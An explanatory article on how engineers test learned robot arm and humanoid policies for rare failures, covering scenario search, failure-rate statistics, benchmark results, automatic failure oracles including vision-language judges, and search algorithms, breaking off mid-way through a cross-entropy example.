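# Searching for rare failures of robot manipulation and humanoid policies

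## Robot policies, test scenarios and why rare failures are hard to find

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot observes (camera images, joint angles, sometimes a written instruction) into movements. Engineers used to write these programs by hand, each for one job in one fixed place. Increasingly they train them from data, and a trained policy has no list of rules that someone could read to find mistakes. So engineers test it in many situations, often in simulation, and look for the ones where it fails. This is easy when failures are common, but when a policy fails only once in ten thousand attempts, testers have to search for failures deliberately. They have borrowed many of their search methods from people who test aircraft systems and automated cars.

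### The policies under test

Most learned policies for robot arms imitate people. A human operator steers the arm through a task, and a neural network learns to reproduce the operator's movements from the camera images and joint readings recorded at the same time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such demonstrations for each physical task in *RoboDojo*, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, and split them among four operators so that one person's habits would not dominate the data.

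A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so one policy can attempt many tasks. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot data. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) judges that VLAs cover only a small fraction of the behaviours a general-purpose robot would need and fall well short of human reliability.

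Legged robots and humanoids also need a whole-body controller, which moves all the joints together to keep the robot balanced while it walks, reaches or carries objects. The controller's most obvious failure is letting the robot fall.

All of these policies act in a closed loop, so small errors can grow. Many recent arm policies predict a short run of actions, carry out the first few, and predict again from the new camera images. If the gripper closes a centimetre too high on a mug, the mug tilts. The next image then looks less like anything in the demonstrations and the next prediction gets worse, so the robot may drop the mug ten seconds after the original error.

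Engineers can sometimes prove that a policy is safe if it is a small neural network. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, regard networks with millions or billions of parameters as generally too large for such proofs. The remaining option is black-box testing, in which the tester gives the system inputs and observes its outputs without using information about its internal workings.

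### A scenario as a list of variables

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf. A scenario is everything that the tester fixes or draws at random for one test, and a rollout is one run of the policy in one scenario, simulated or physical. For the mug, a short list of variables would be:

- the shape of the mug
- the friction between mug and gripper
- the mug's position on the table
- the lighting
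- the wording of the instruction ("put the mug on the shelf", "tidy that cup away")
- a nudge, when somebody bumps the arm

Ten settings for each variable give a million scenarios, which would take almost two years to run at one minute per rollout. The nudge is also more than one variable, since its force, direction and timing can all vary. If the tester allows a disturbance at every time step, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the rollout.

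Agia reports that VLAs remain highly sensitive to the shape, pose and appearance of objects, to lighting, to the phrasing of the instruction, and to scene features unrelated to the task. He says designers may find the resulting failures difficult or impossible to anticipate, which is the main argument for searching for them automatically. Benchmark builders already vary many of the same factors. At each reset, the RoboDojo simulator draws the objects, their positions, the clutter, the lighting and the background textures. It uses a fixed random seed, so testers can recreate any scene exactly, which engineers need to do to make much use of a failure.

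A search for failures then runs as a loop:

1. A program proposes a scenario.
2. The policy runs in it.
3. A failure oracle (the rule, program or model that decides whether a rollout failed) judges the result.
4. The search program uses the judgement to choose the next scenario, ideally one closer to failure.
5. Engineers repeat the simulated failures on a physical robot, because some of them come from the simulator and not from the policy.
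6. They retrain the policy on the failures that hold up, and start again with the new version.

Plain random testing is this loop without step 4. Nothing learned from one rollout affects the choice of the next.

### Three questions that testers can ask

Corso and colleagues write a sequence of disturbances as $x$, the resulting behaviour as $f(x)$, and the requirement the system should meet as $\psi$. They also assume a model $p(x)$ of how likely each sequence is in the real environment. They use this notation to distinguish three tasks.

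Falsification looks for any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. In the mug example, it could find a failure with a greasy mug that has an odd handle, under a flickering lamp, with a shove just as the gripper opens. This is a real failure, but those conditions may never occur together in a kitchen.

Most-likely failure analysis searches for the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$. This might be quite an ordinary scenario, such as a plain white mug near the table's edge in evening light. An engineer would normally want to fix that failure before the one with the greasy mug.

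Failure probability estimation gives an estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$, the probability that a scenario drawn from $p(x)$ ends in failure. Anyone deciding whether the robot may go on sale needs this number, and Corso and colleagues link it to acceptance and certification.

The overall failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failing scenario. Suppose that scenario turns up once in a million mugs. The policy could still fail once in a thousand if a thousand different scenarios, each about that likely, all end in failure. A tester who found and fixed only the most likely one would barely change the failure rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the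 rest of the space unexplored.

One response is to estimate the failure probability and get the other answers along the way. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that an estimator has to find failures in order to estimate how common they are, and that the tester can then pick out the likeliest among them. This seems right wherever the tester can write down $p(x)$. That is hard for a home robot, because it requires knowing how often people own handleless mugs, leave the lights off or bump into the arm. Falsification doesn't require this knowledge, so it is still possible when the other two tasks are not.

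### How long random testing takes

Let $p$ now stand for the policy's failure rate, and suppose the tester draws scenarios independently, with the same probabilities as in real use. The chance that $n$ rollouts all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If they all do, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every failure rate for which this chance is below 0.05. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the largest failure rate the tester cannot rule out is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

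To show that the mug policy fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 rollouts without a failure. At one minute each, these take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous testing. If one failure occurs, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs about 47,000 rollouts to support the same claim. Retraining changes the policy, so the count must then start again from zero.

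Whether a target of 1 failure in 10,000 is too strict depends on how many robots are running and what they handle. At that rate, a robot that puts away 20 mugs a day would drop one about every 500 days, which most households might forgive. A company with a thousand such robots would see about two drops a day, and it would want a much lower rate if the robots handled knives or pans of hot oil.

One minute per rollout is realistic for a physical arm. Chen and colleagues took 202 minutes, including resets, to run 180 physical trials of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They ran ten trials per task, which is normal in robotics but very few for finding rare failures. If a policy succeeds in all ten trials, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, slightly below the 30% given by $3/n$.

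Simulation helps, though the gain can be modest with VLAs. Using eight graphics cards, with π0.5 running on a separate server, Chen and colleagues reached 64 simulation steps per second in total. If each step covers 1/25 of a second, matching the rate at which they recorded their training data, that is about two and a half times real time, and the 500 hours shrink to roughly 200. Simulating and rendering the scenes took most of the time, and the speed rose only to 77 steps per second with no policy running.

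The rule of three also bounds only the average failure rate across all scenarios. If one mug in a thousand is wet, about 30 of 30,000 rollouts will involve a wet mug, and 30 successes there show only that the policy drops fewer than about one wet mug in ten. Rare failures tend to occur in conditions like these, which seldom arise but often make the policy fail, and random testing spends nearly all its time on other conditions.

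A guided search reaches corner cases much faster than random sampling, but the $3/n$ bound no longer applies, because the search does not draw scenarios as often as they occur in use. An introduction to these methods from Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure. The usual way to estimate the failure rate is importance sampling, which draws failure-prone scenarios more often and then corrects for having done so.

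### What average scores hide

Developers mostly report a success rate or score averaged over a set of tasks, which is much coarser than any of this. RoboDojo shows how much such an average can hide. Chen and colleagues ran 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and scored each rollout out of 100, with credit for partial progress. For the 12 tasks that test generalisation, they ran half the rollouts in the standard scene and half with changes to the background, lighting, task objects and clutter, with up to 25 stray objects on the table.

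| Policy | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 93% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67% |
| π0.5 | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72% |
| X-VLA | 17.92 | 3.04 | 83% |

Of the 30 policies, 29 scored at least 64% lower in randomised scenes than in standard ones. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, went from 0.03 to 0.06, so it scored close to zero in both settings. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA leads the benchmark overall and in standard scenes, but ranks seventh in randomised scenes. Its published generalisation score of 11.77 is the mean of its standard and randomised scores, so it doesn't show how the policy performs in either setting.

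There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. The demonstrations for these 12 tasks all came from the standard scene, with 100 extra trajectories of simple pick-and-place in varied surroundings, so a drop was expected, though not one this large. The randomised half also changes everything at once, so an engineer cannot tell from the scores whether the lamp or the clutter caused the drop.

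These failures are also common. The best policy completed 8.8% of its simulated rollouts, averaged over the benchmark's five categories, against 76% for human experts who controlled the same simulated robot. A tester can find a failure in any of these policies within minutes. For general-purpose policies at this level, a search is useful for mapping which conditions cause which failures. The 30,000-rollout problem applies to narrower policies that already work well, or to better general-purpose policies in the future.

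Results in the physical trials are equally uneven. π0.5 did best of ten policies, with an average success rate of 12.8% over 18 tasks. It succeeded in 60% of its trials at stacking bowls. None of the ten policies hung the mugs in any of their ten trials each, while human operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded every time.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let the testers choose the scenarios. Evaluators at seven universities set up whatever scene and task they liked on the same type of robot arm, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better and why. Including extra runs of the remaining policies on each task, the study collected 4,284 physical rollouts of seven policies. Compared with these full results, a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did not rank the policies reliably.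 A test that small is also too small to show how a policy fails.

The evaluators' notes are more informative than the ranking. Across the seven policies, picking up, placing and pushing objects went comparatively well. Using tools, handling cloth and aligning things precisely went badly, and the arm often froze. The strongest policy in the full results, π0-FAST-DROID, did worse in dim light, confused objects of similar colour or shape, and moved when told to do nothing. A language model wrote these summaries from the notes, so the individual incidents should be read with some caution, although the team checked the model's comparative claims against the win rates and most held.

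RoboArena lists coping with varied lighting, viewpoints and backgrounds among its policies' main strengths, but in RoboDojo such changes, together with new objects and clutter, sharply lowered nearly every score. Training data probably explain much of the difference. The RoboArena policies had trained on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations from many real places, and the RoboDojo policies mostly on one standard scene. If training data are the reason, a tester cannot assume that the variables that cause failures in one policy will also cause them in another, and has to search again for each policy.

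RoboArena's evaluators did not search for failures, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that its design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. The evaluators did notice that π0-FAST-DROID sometimes carried an object to the right place but never opened the gripper, a failure that an automatic tester could easily miss. In the mug task, a program that checked only the mug's final position would record such a rollout as a success.

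## Deciding automatically whether a robot has failed

After every rollout, a search program needs a judgment of whether the robot failed, which it uses to choose the next scenario. Having people watch tens of thousands of rollouts for each new version of the policy would take far too long, so testers use an automatic check called a failure oracle. The search will not find any kind of failure that the oracle misses, and engineers will waste time examining successful rollouts that it flags as failures.

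A collision check catches many failures of automated cars, because a car should touch almost nothing but the road and a driving simulator records exactly when two objects touch. This check alone is not enough for a robot arm, which has to touch things to do its job. To put a mug on a shelf, the arm must touch the mug, and the mug must touch the shelf. Knocking a nearby wine glass is a mistake, but brushing a curtain hardly matters. Falls are easier to detect, since a tester can count one whenever a legged robot's torso drops below some height, but that check would miss a humanoid that drops the mug while staying on its feet.

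Completing the task and doing it safely are also separate matters, so a tester who cares about both needs two verdicts for each rollout. The arm may knock the glass to the floor and still put the mug on the shelf, or it may freeze with the mug on the table and harm nothing. A success rate counts the first rollout as a success and the second as a failure, though most households would prefer the second.

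One way to grade harm comes from Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*. They assume that a household robot will sometimes break down and estimate how much damage would follow. They divide the robot into its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object, and define the impact of a failure at time $t$ as

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} P_t(x_t, e_i, r_j \mid \text{failure})\; S(e_i, r_j)$$

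Here $x_t$ is the robot's state, $e_i$ is a person or thing nearby and $r_j$ is one of the three parts. $P_t$ is the probability that a failure at that moment leads to a harmful interaction between $e_i$ and $r_j$, and $S$ is how bad the interaction would be. Hot coffee gets a higher $S$ than iced water, even if the robot is equally likely to spill either. Someone still has to choose the values of $S$. Nguyen and colleagues' simulator measures the aftermath of a failure by contact points and forces, which would be much the same for both drinks.

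### Task predicates

The usual oracle in simulation is a task predicate, a true-or-false condition on the simulator's state. For the mug, a programmer might write:

- the base of the mug is within 1 cm of the height of the shelf
- the centre of the mug lies between the shelf's edges
- the command sent to the gripper is "open"

A rollout succeeds as soon as all three conditions hold. The gripper condition is there to catch failures like the one RoboArena's evaluators noticed, in which the arm carried an object to the right place but never let go. The predicate considers only one instant, so it still passes a mug that is sliding towards the edge. It also passes a rollout that broke the wine glass, and one in which the mug landed hard enough to chip. It fails a mug that the robot set down neatly on a folded cloth, because the cloth raises the mug by 2 cm.

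Hand-written success predicates in published benchmarks sometimes accept a rollout that did not do what the instruction asked, and sometimes reject one that did. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these errors phantom successes and silent failures. Their paper, *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the predicates of 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks (RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo).

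The audit used a language model to read each task's instruction and the code of its predicate, and to propose up to four states on which the two would disagree. The model then wrote a short program to create each state in the simulator, where the original predicate ran unchanged. A separate vision-language model used rendered images and the predicate's verdict, but not the code, to decide whether the disagreement was real. Of the 568 proposed states, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the visual check and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects (40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures) remained in 49 tasks.

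One of the phantom successes shows that the gripper condition in the mug predicate doesn't work. The task was to place a computer mouse on a stand, and the predicate required the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper command to be "open". The audit program held the mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the open command. The predicate returned success on the next simulation step, while the fingers still gripped the mouse at that height.

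The direction of the errors varied by benchmark. RoboCasa365 had 17 phantom successes and 1 silent failure, RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 and 11, and RoboDojo had 3 and 9. RoboDojo's scores may therefore be slightly too low, although a handful of defective predicates cannot explain success rates below 10%.

Song and colleagues repaired the predicates in three steps. They measured the force between fingers and object instead of reading the gripper command, matched the conditions to the instruction, and required success to last for one second. With the last change, the predicate rejects a stack of blocks that is already toppling, which the original accepted. The repaired predicates still accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations. Rescoring the same rollouts with the repaired predicates changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of one policy's rollouts. With an error rate that high, the original predicates could not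 reliably measure failures that happen once in a thousand rollouts. The audit could find only defects that a language model thought of, and it relied on another model to confirm them, so other defects probably remain.

Even a correct predicate returns only true or false. It returns the same value for a mug that comes to rest a millimetre from the edge of the shelf as for one in the middle, so its output doesn't show when the search is getting close to a failure.

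### Requirements over time

Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities over time, can supply that sign. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey its use in robotics. The simplest STL statement compares a quantity with a threshold, for example "the force is at most 20 newtons". Larger statements combine simple ones with "not", "and", "or" and operators about time:

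- "Always" over the interval $[a,b]$, written $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, means that $\psi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now.
- "Eventually", written $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, means that $\psi$ holds at some moment in that interval.

A third operator, "until", requires one condition to stay true until another becomes true. For example, it can require the gripper to hold the mug until the mug touches the shelf.

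Each statement also has a robustness value $\rho$, which gives the margin by which a rollout satisfied or violated it. For a quantity $\mu$ and a threshold $c$, the standard definitions are

$$\rho(\mu \ge c,\ t) = \mu(t) - c$$

$$\rho(\neg\psi,\ t) = -\rho(\psi,\ t)$$

$$\rho(\psi_1 \wedge \psi_2,\ t) = \min\big(\rho(\psi_1, t),\ \rho(\psi_2, t)\big)$$

$$\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\ t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\psi,\ t')$$

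$$\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\ t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\psi,\ t')$$

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it. "Or" takes the maximum, whereas "and" takes the minimum.

Suppose the gripper squeezes the mug for half a second, and the simulator records the force every tenth of a second. The force must never exceed 20 newtons, so the margin at each moment is 20 minus the force.

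| Time (s) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force (N) | 4 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 16 | 9 |
| Margin (N) | 16 | 9 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 11 |

The robustness value is the smallest margin, −3, so the rollout broke the requirement by 3 newtons. A second requirement might be that the force reaches at least 15 newtons at some point, so that the mug doesn't slip. The largest value of force minus 15 is 8, so the rollout met this requirement by 8 newtons. The robustness value for both requirements together is $\min(-3, 8) = -3$.

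A search program can use these numbers to rank rollouts that a predicate would treat alike. Under the 20-newton limit alone, a rollout whose force peaks at 6 newtons scores 14, and one that peaks at 18 newtons scores 2. Both pass, but the second is much closer to failing, so similar scenarios are worth trying next. Many search algorithms use robustness values for this purpose. STL can also express the one-second rule that Song and colleagues added to their predicates. If $\psi$ means that the mug is on the shelf and free of the gripper, then $\Diamond_{[0,30]}\Box_{[0,1]}\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ stays true for a full second, starting at some point in the first 30 seconds.

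Robustness values also have weaknesses. The minimum doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, so a squeeze of 23 newtons scores the same whether it lasts a tenth of a second or ten seconds. Combining margins in different units also distorts the search. If the tester combines a force margin of 2 newtons with a distance margin of 0.005 metres, the minimum is 0.005, so the search will be guided by millimetre shifts of the mug and not by the force. Testers usually divide each margin by a typical value first, and their choice of that value affects which failures the search finds.

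STL also needs measurable quantities, such as the positions of objects. A simulator has these positions, but a physical robot that works from camera images usually doesn't. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that even checking "the gripper is holding the object" needs an extra detector, which adds its own errors. They instead use a pretrained network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar scenes. The tester supplies reference images, and a condition holds while the current image's list is close enough to the list for one of them.

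In a worked example from Kapoor and colleagues, the condition is that the gripper has not grasped the object. Over four time steps, the distance to the reference images rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the last step violates the condition by about 0.02, and the gripper has in fact grasped the object in that frame. Kapoor and colleagues set the thresholds using data reserved for that purpose. They caution that the distance between images may not reflect the distinction the tester cares about.

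### Comparing two rollouts

Sometimes a tester cannot define a correct rollout but can say how two rollouts should relate. For example, if a robot fetches an apple when told to "pick the apple", it should do much the same when told to "grab the apple". Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and they can check it without separately defining success.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, wrote five of these relations for VLAs. Three describe changes that should leave the gripper's path nearly the same:

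- a synonym for the verb in the instruction
- an extra object away from the target
- a slight change in brightness

The other two should change the path. If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the robot should move differently or stay still. If the tester moves the apple, the path should shift roughly in proportion.

Valle and colleagues compared paths with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to end, without either turning back. For the three harmless changes, the relation is $d_F(\tau_1, \tau_2) \le \delta$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two paths and $\delta$ is a tolerance. For the negated instruction, the inequality is reversed. For an apple moved by a distance $\|\Delta p\|$, the relation is $\alpha\|\Delta p\| \le d_F \le \beta\|\Delta p\|$, where the tester chooses $\alpha$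 and $\beta$.

They tested five VLAs (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on two simulated robots and four tasks: picking up an object, moving one near another, putting one on another and putting one inside another. They started with 1,864 rollouts that had passed the simulator's task predicates and applied each relation once to each rollout, which gave 9,320 pairs. The table shows how many follow-up rollouts failed the task predicate, broke the relation, or did both, at three tolerances.

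| Tolerance | Failed predicate only | Broke relation only | Both | Share of pairs that broke the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 25% |

(The paper's text misprints 882 as 8,882, which its stated total of 5,177 rules out.)

The last column depends largely on the tolerances, which Valle and colleagues set at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. About 80%, 50% and 20% of the pairs were therefore bound to exceed them. The overlap between broken relations and failed predicates is more informative. At a tolerance of 0.1 metres, 51% of the pairs that broke a relation also failed the predicate, and at 0.3 metres 62% did. The predicates rejected 4,295 follow-up rollouts in all, or 46%, although the same policies had succeeded before the change.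 The robot may have behaved correctly in some of these, since a fifth of the follow-ups told it not to do the task.

To see what the two oracles caught, two experts watched videos of 192 of the failures and described them. Failures that only the predicates found were mostly unfinished tasks or actions in the wrong order. The relations exposed more collisions, unstable movements and roundabout paths, many of them in rollouts that reached the goal. At the loosest tolerance, adding an irrelevant object was the change that most often broke the relation in 14 of the 20 combinations of policy and task.

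A broken relation suggests a failure but doesn't prove one. Many VLAs produce actions by gradually removing random noise, so two runs of the same scenario can follow different paths, and both may be fine. A tester should first repeat the unchanged scenario several times to learn how much the path varies by chance. The relations can also miss failures, because a policy that slams the mug down just as hard in both rollouts satisfies them. Each test also needs two rollouts, unless the tester can reuse the original for several comparisons.

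### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. A tester can give it the robot's instruction and a recording of the rollout and ask whether the robot succeeded. This needs no simulator state and no task-specific code, so the same model could in principle assess any robot, including a physical one.

Such a judge needs examples of failure, which robot datasets mostly lack, so developers make them. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025) altered successful demonstrations of 79 simulated tasks to fail in seven ways, including the gripper not closing or letting the object slip, and the arm going to the wrong place, turning to the wrong angle or picking the wrong object. They trained a model called AHA on the resulting 49,000 examples to detect failures and explain them in words. They reported that, across several datasets and measures,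 it beat the next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o with examples in its prompt, by 10.3%.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, added recordings of real robots. They couldn't alter the recorded movements, so they created failures by changing the instruction, which made a correct rollout a failure at a different task. In other examples they replaced the final picture with the first, as if the robot had done nothing. They trained their model, also called Guardian, on more than 36,000 real and simulated examples. On three sets of real recordings not used in training, it judged 86%, 77% and 85% of individual steps correctly, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. In one error, it accepted a grasp although the gripper had missed the plate.

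Pacaud and colleagues also used Guardian to check each step of a manipulation system while it ran and trigger up to three retries. The average success rate on ten simulated tasks rose from 45% to 54%. A retry after a false alarm takes only a few seconds, so a judge can help there even if it is often wrong, but a search for rare failures needs a much more accurate one.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measures how well these judges work on data their developers did not choose. (Nguyen and colleagues' simulator of the same name, which injects faults such as a stuck joint or a weak grip, is unrelated.) The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve with real robots and two simulated, and keeps the outcome labels that each source supplied. Three quarters of the failures were neither staged nor edited. Thirteen models judged whether each attempt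 had succeeded.

They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model labels correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. Averaged over the sources, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best at 0.77, the open model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.75, and Guardian reached 0.63. Guardian scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the two sources that its developers, Pacaud and colleagues, had built. On the other eleven sources that contain both successes and failures, it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general-purpose model it was made from.

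All five specialised judges scored below the general models they came from, though in two cases the gap was tiny. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81%, but 80% of the examples in its developers' test were failures. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same source, it labelled 58 as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes.

How well a model did depended mostly on what it had to detect. Models usually detected when the robot had moved the wrong object. They did badly when the outcome depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole, and none scored above 0.60 on an assembly dataset of that kind. Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's written reasoning, without a fixed protocol, and found that the model tended to label doubtful cases as successes. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and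 Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly inside the bowl, although the bowl is empty in every later frame.

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) found a much cruder bias in a pilot test of 24 simulated videos, where four open models labelled every rollout a success.

FailBench contains only arms with two-finger grippers at tables, so these models' accuracy in judging humanoids or robot hands with several fingers is unknown. It also tests only whether the task succeeded, so its scores don't measure whether a model would notice the broken wine glass.

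### When failures are rare

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 sounds usable, and for a weak policy it is. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that fail, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and $c$ its specificity (the share of successful rollouts it passes). The share of flagged rollouts that are real failures is then

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Suppose the judge's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ are both 0.77, and 1% of 10,000 rollouts fail. The judge flags 77 of the 100 real failures. It also flags 2,277 of the 9,900 successes (23%). Only about 3% of the 2,354 flagged rollouts are real failures.

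| Rollouts that fail | Flagged rollouts that are real failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% |

So when the same judge flags an attempt as a failure, it is nearly always right if the policy is as poor as those in RoboDojo, and nearly always wrong if the policy fails once in 10,000 attempts. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how the errors divide between missed failures and false flags. A model that tends to judge attempts successful might have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94, which average to the same 0.77. If 1% of attempts failed, about 9% of its flags would be real, but it would miss 40 of every 100 failures.

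These figures assume that the tester draws scenarios at random. False alarms are a greater risk for a search program, because it moves towards whatever the judge flags. In the 1% example, false alarms outnumber detected failures by 30 to 1, so the first scenario flagged is probably a false alarm. False alarms tend to have causes, such as a white mug on a white shelf or an arm that blocks the camera, so the judge will wrongly flag similar scenarios too. The program can then settle on a cluster of scenarios that look like reliable failures but in which the robot does nothing wrong. If false alarms were random, nearby scenarios would mostly pass and the program would move on.

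Testers vary the same conditions that can mislead a judge. In the benchmark *GridWM-Judge*, which uses simple grid worlds, verdicts change with the wording of the question, the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn, though none of these affects the outcome. Still, the search may not drift towards false alarms. If it reaches a region where the policy fails half the time, about three quarters of the flags there will be real failures.

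In simulation, the best protection against wrong verdicts is to check the physical state wherever it can settle the question. The tester can read contact forces, the final position of a mug or whether a glass fell over directly from the simulator, and use a vision-language model only for things that are hard to write as a predicate, such as whether a table looks tidy. The tester can also check the model by rendering the same recorded movements with a different camera or lamp. If the verdict changes, the model was wrong at least once, because the rollout was the same.

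Combining several vision-language judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, counting only rollouts flagged by two judges like the one in the example would raise the share of real failures among the flagged rollouts from 3% to about 10%, and would catch 59 of the 100 failures. But in FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma were both wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong, about twice what independent errors would give. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at three times the cost, and it scored only 0.55 on assembly. Combining different kinds of oracle seems more promising, since a force limit and a model that looks at pictures should rarely fail in the same rollouts.

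Discarding the model's low-confidence verdicts doesn't work well either. Saurabh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 simulated videos and found only a weak correlation between a model's uncertainty and its errors. Cropping the recording to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score in FailBench by 2.3 points, which is far too little to solve the problem.

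The remaining option is human review. At half a minute per clip, a reviewer could check the 2,354 flagged rollouts in about 20 hours, a quarter of the time needed to watch all 10,000. Finding the missed failures is harder because the 7,646 unflagged rollouts contain only 23 of them, so the reviewer would have to watch about 330 clips to find each one. It makes sense to review a few clips from each new cluster as soon as the search finds it, before the program runs thousands of rollouts there. Human review matters even more on a physical robot, where the simulator's state is unavailable, and wrist force sensors can catch some of the contact errors that cameras miss.

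## Algorithms that search for failures

When the failure oracle returns a robustness value, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. If $x$ is a scenario and $f(x)$ the resulting rollout, the search program looks for

$$\min_{x}\ \rho\big(\psi, f(x)\big)$$

and can stop as soon as it finds a value below zero. The policy is a black box, so the program has no formula for $\rho$ that it could differentiate.

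*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A scenario consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. If the throttle is fully open for only the first three settings and the brake stays off, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and the robustness value is 0.42. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the value is −0.21, a violation that ends the search.

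### Sampling without feedback

Plain random testing tends to leave clumps and gaps, so testers sometimes use sequences that spread the test points more evenly. Star discrepancy measures unevenness as the largest difference, over all regions, between the share of points in a region and the region's share of the whole space. For 100 points, Dang (2018) gives values of 0.1 for an ordinary random number generator, 0.05 for the Halton sequence and 0.048 for the Faure sequence.

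Spacing test points evenly helps most when there are few variables. Suppose a policy fails in a square patch that covers a tenth of the range of each of two variables, or 1% of the space. A hundred random points miss the patch 37% of the time, while a 10-by-10 grid always hits it. With six variables, a grid of the same spacing needs a million points. The chance that a random point hits a failure region depends only on the region's share of the space, so finding a region that fills 1% of it takes about 100 random rollouts on average, however many variables there are. Random sampling also works no worse when rollouts are scored only as success or failure, so it is a stronger baseline than it looks.

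### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the worst-scoring fraction, fits a new probability distribution to those scenarios, and draws the next batch from that distribution.

Take the mug task with two variables, the friction coefficient $\mu$ between the mug and the rubber finger pads, and the distance $d$, in centimetres, by which the mug stands beyond its usual place. Two fingers press with 5 newtons each, so friction can hold up to $10\mu$ newtons. The mug weighs 3 newtons, and each extra centimetre costs 0.5 newtons of grip because the fingers close further off centre. If the requirement is that the grip can always hold more than the mug's weight, the robustness value is the margin

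$$\rho = 10\mu - 0.5d - 3$$

This formula replaces the simulator, and the search program receives only the scores. The program starts with friction normally distributed with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.10, and position with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 cm. An average scenario scores 5 newtons, and only about one in 5,000 scores below zero.

In each round the program runs 1,000 rollouts and keeps the worst 100. It then sets each variable's mean and standard deviation to those of the 100 kept scenarios. The average results for each round are as follows.

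| Round | Friction (mean ± s.d.) | Mug position in cm (mean ± s.d.) | Highest score among the worst 100 | Rollouts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 3.2 N | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 2.5 ± 1.5 | 1.1 N | 1% |
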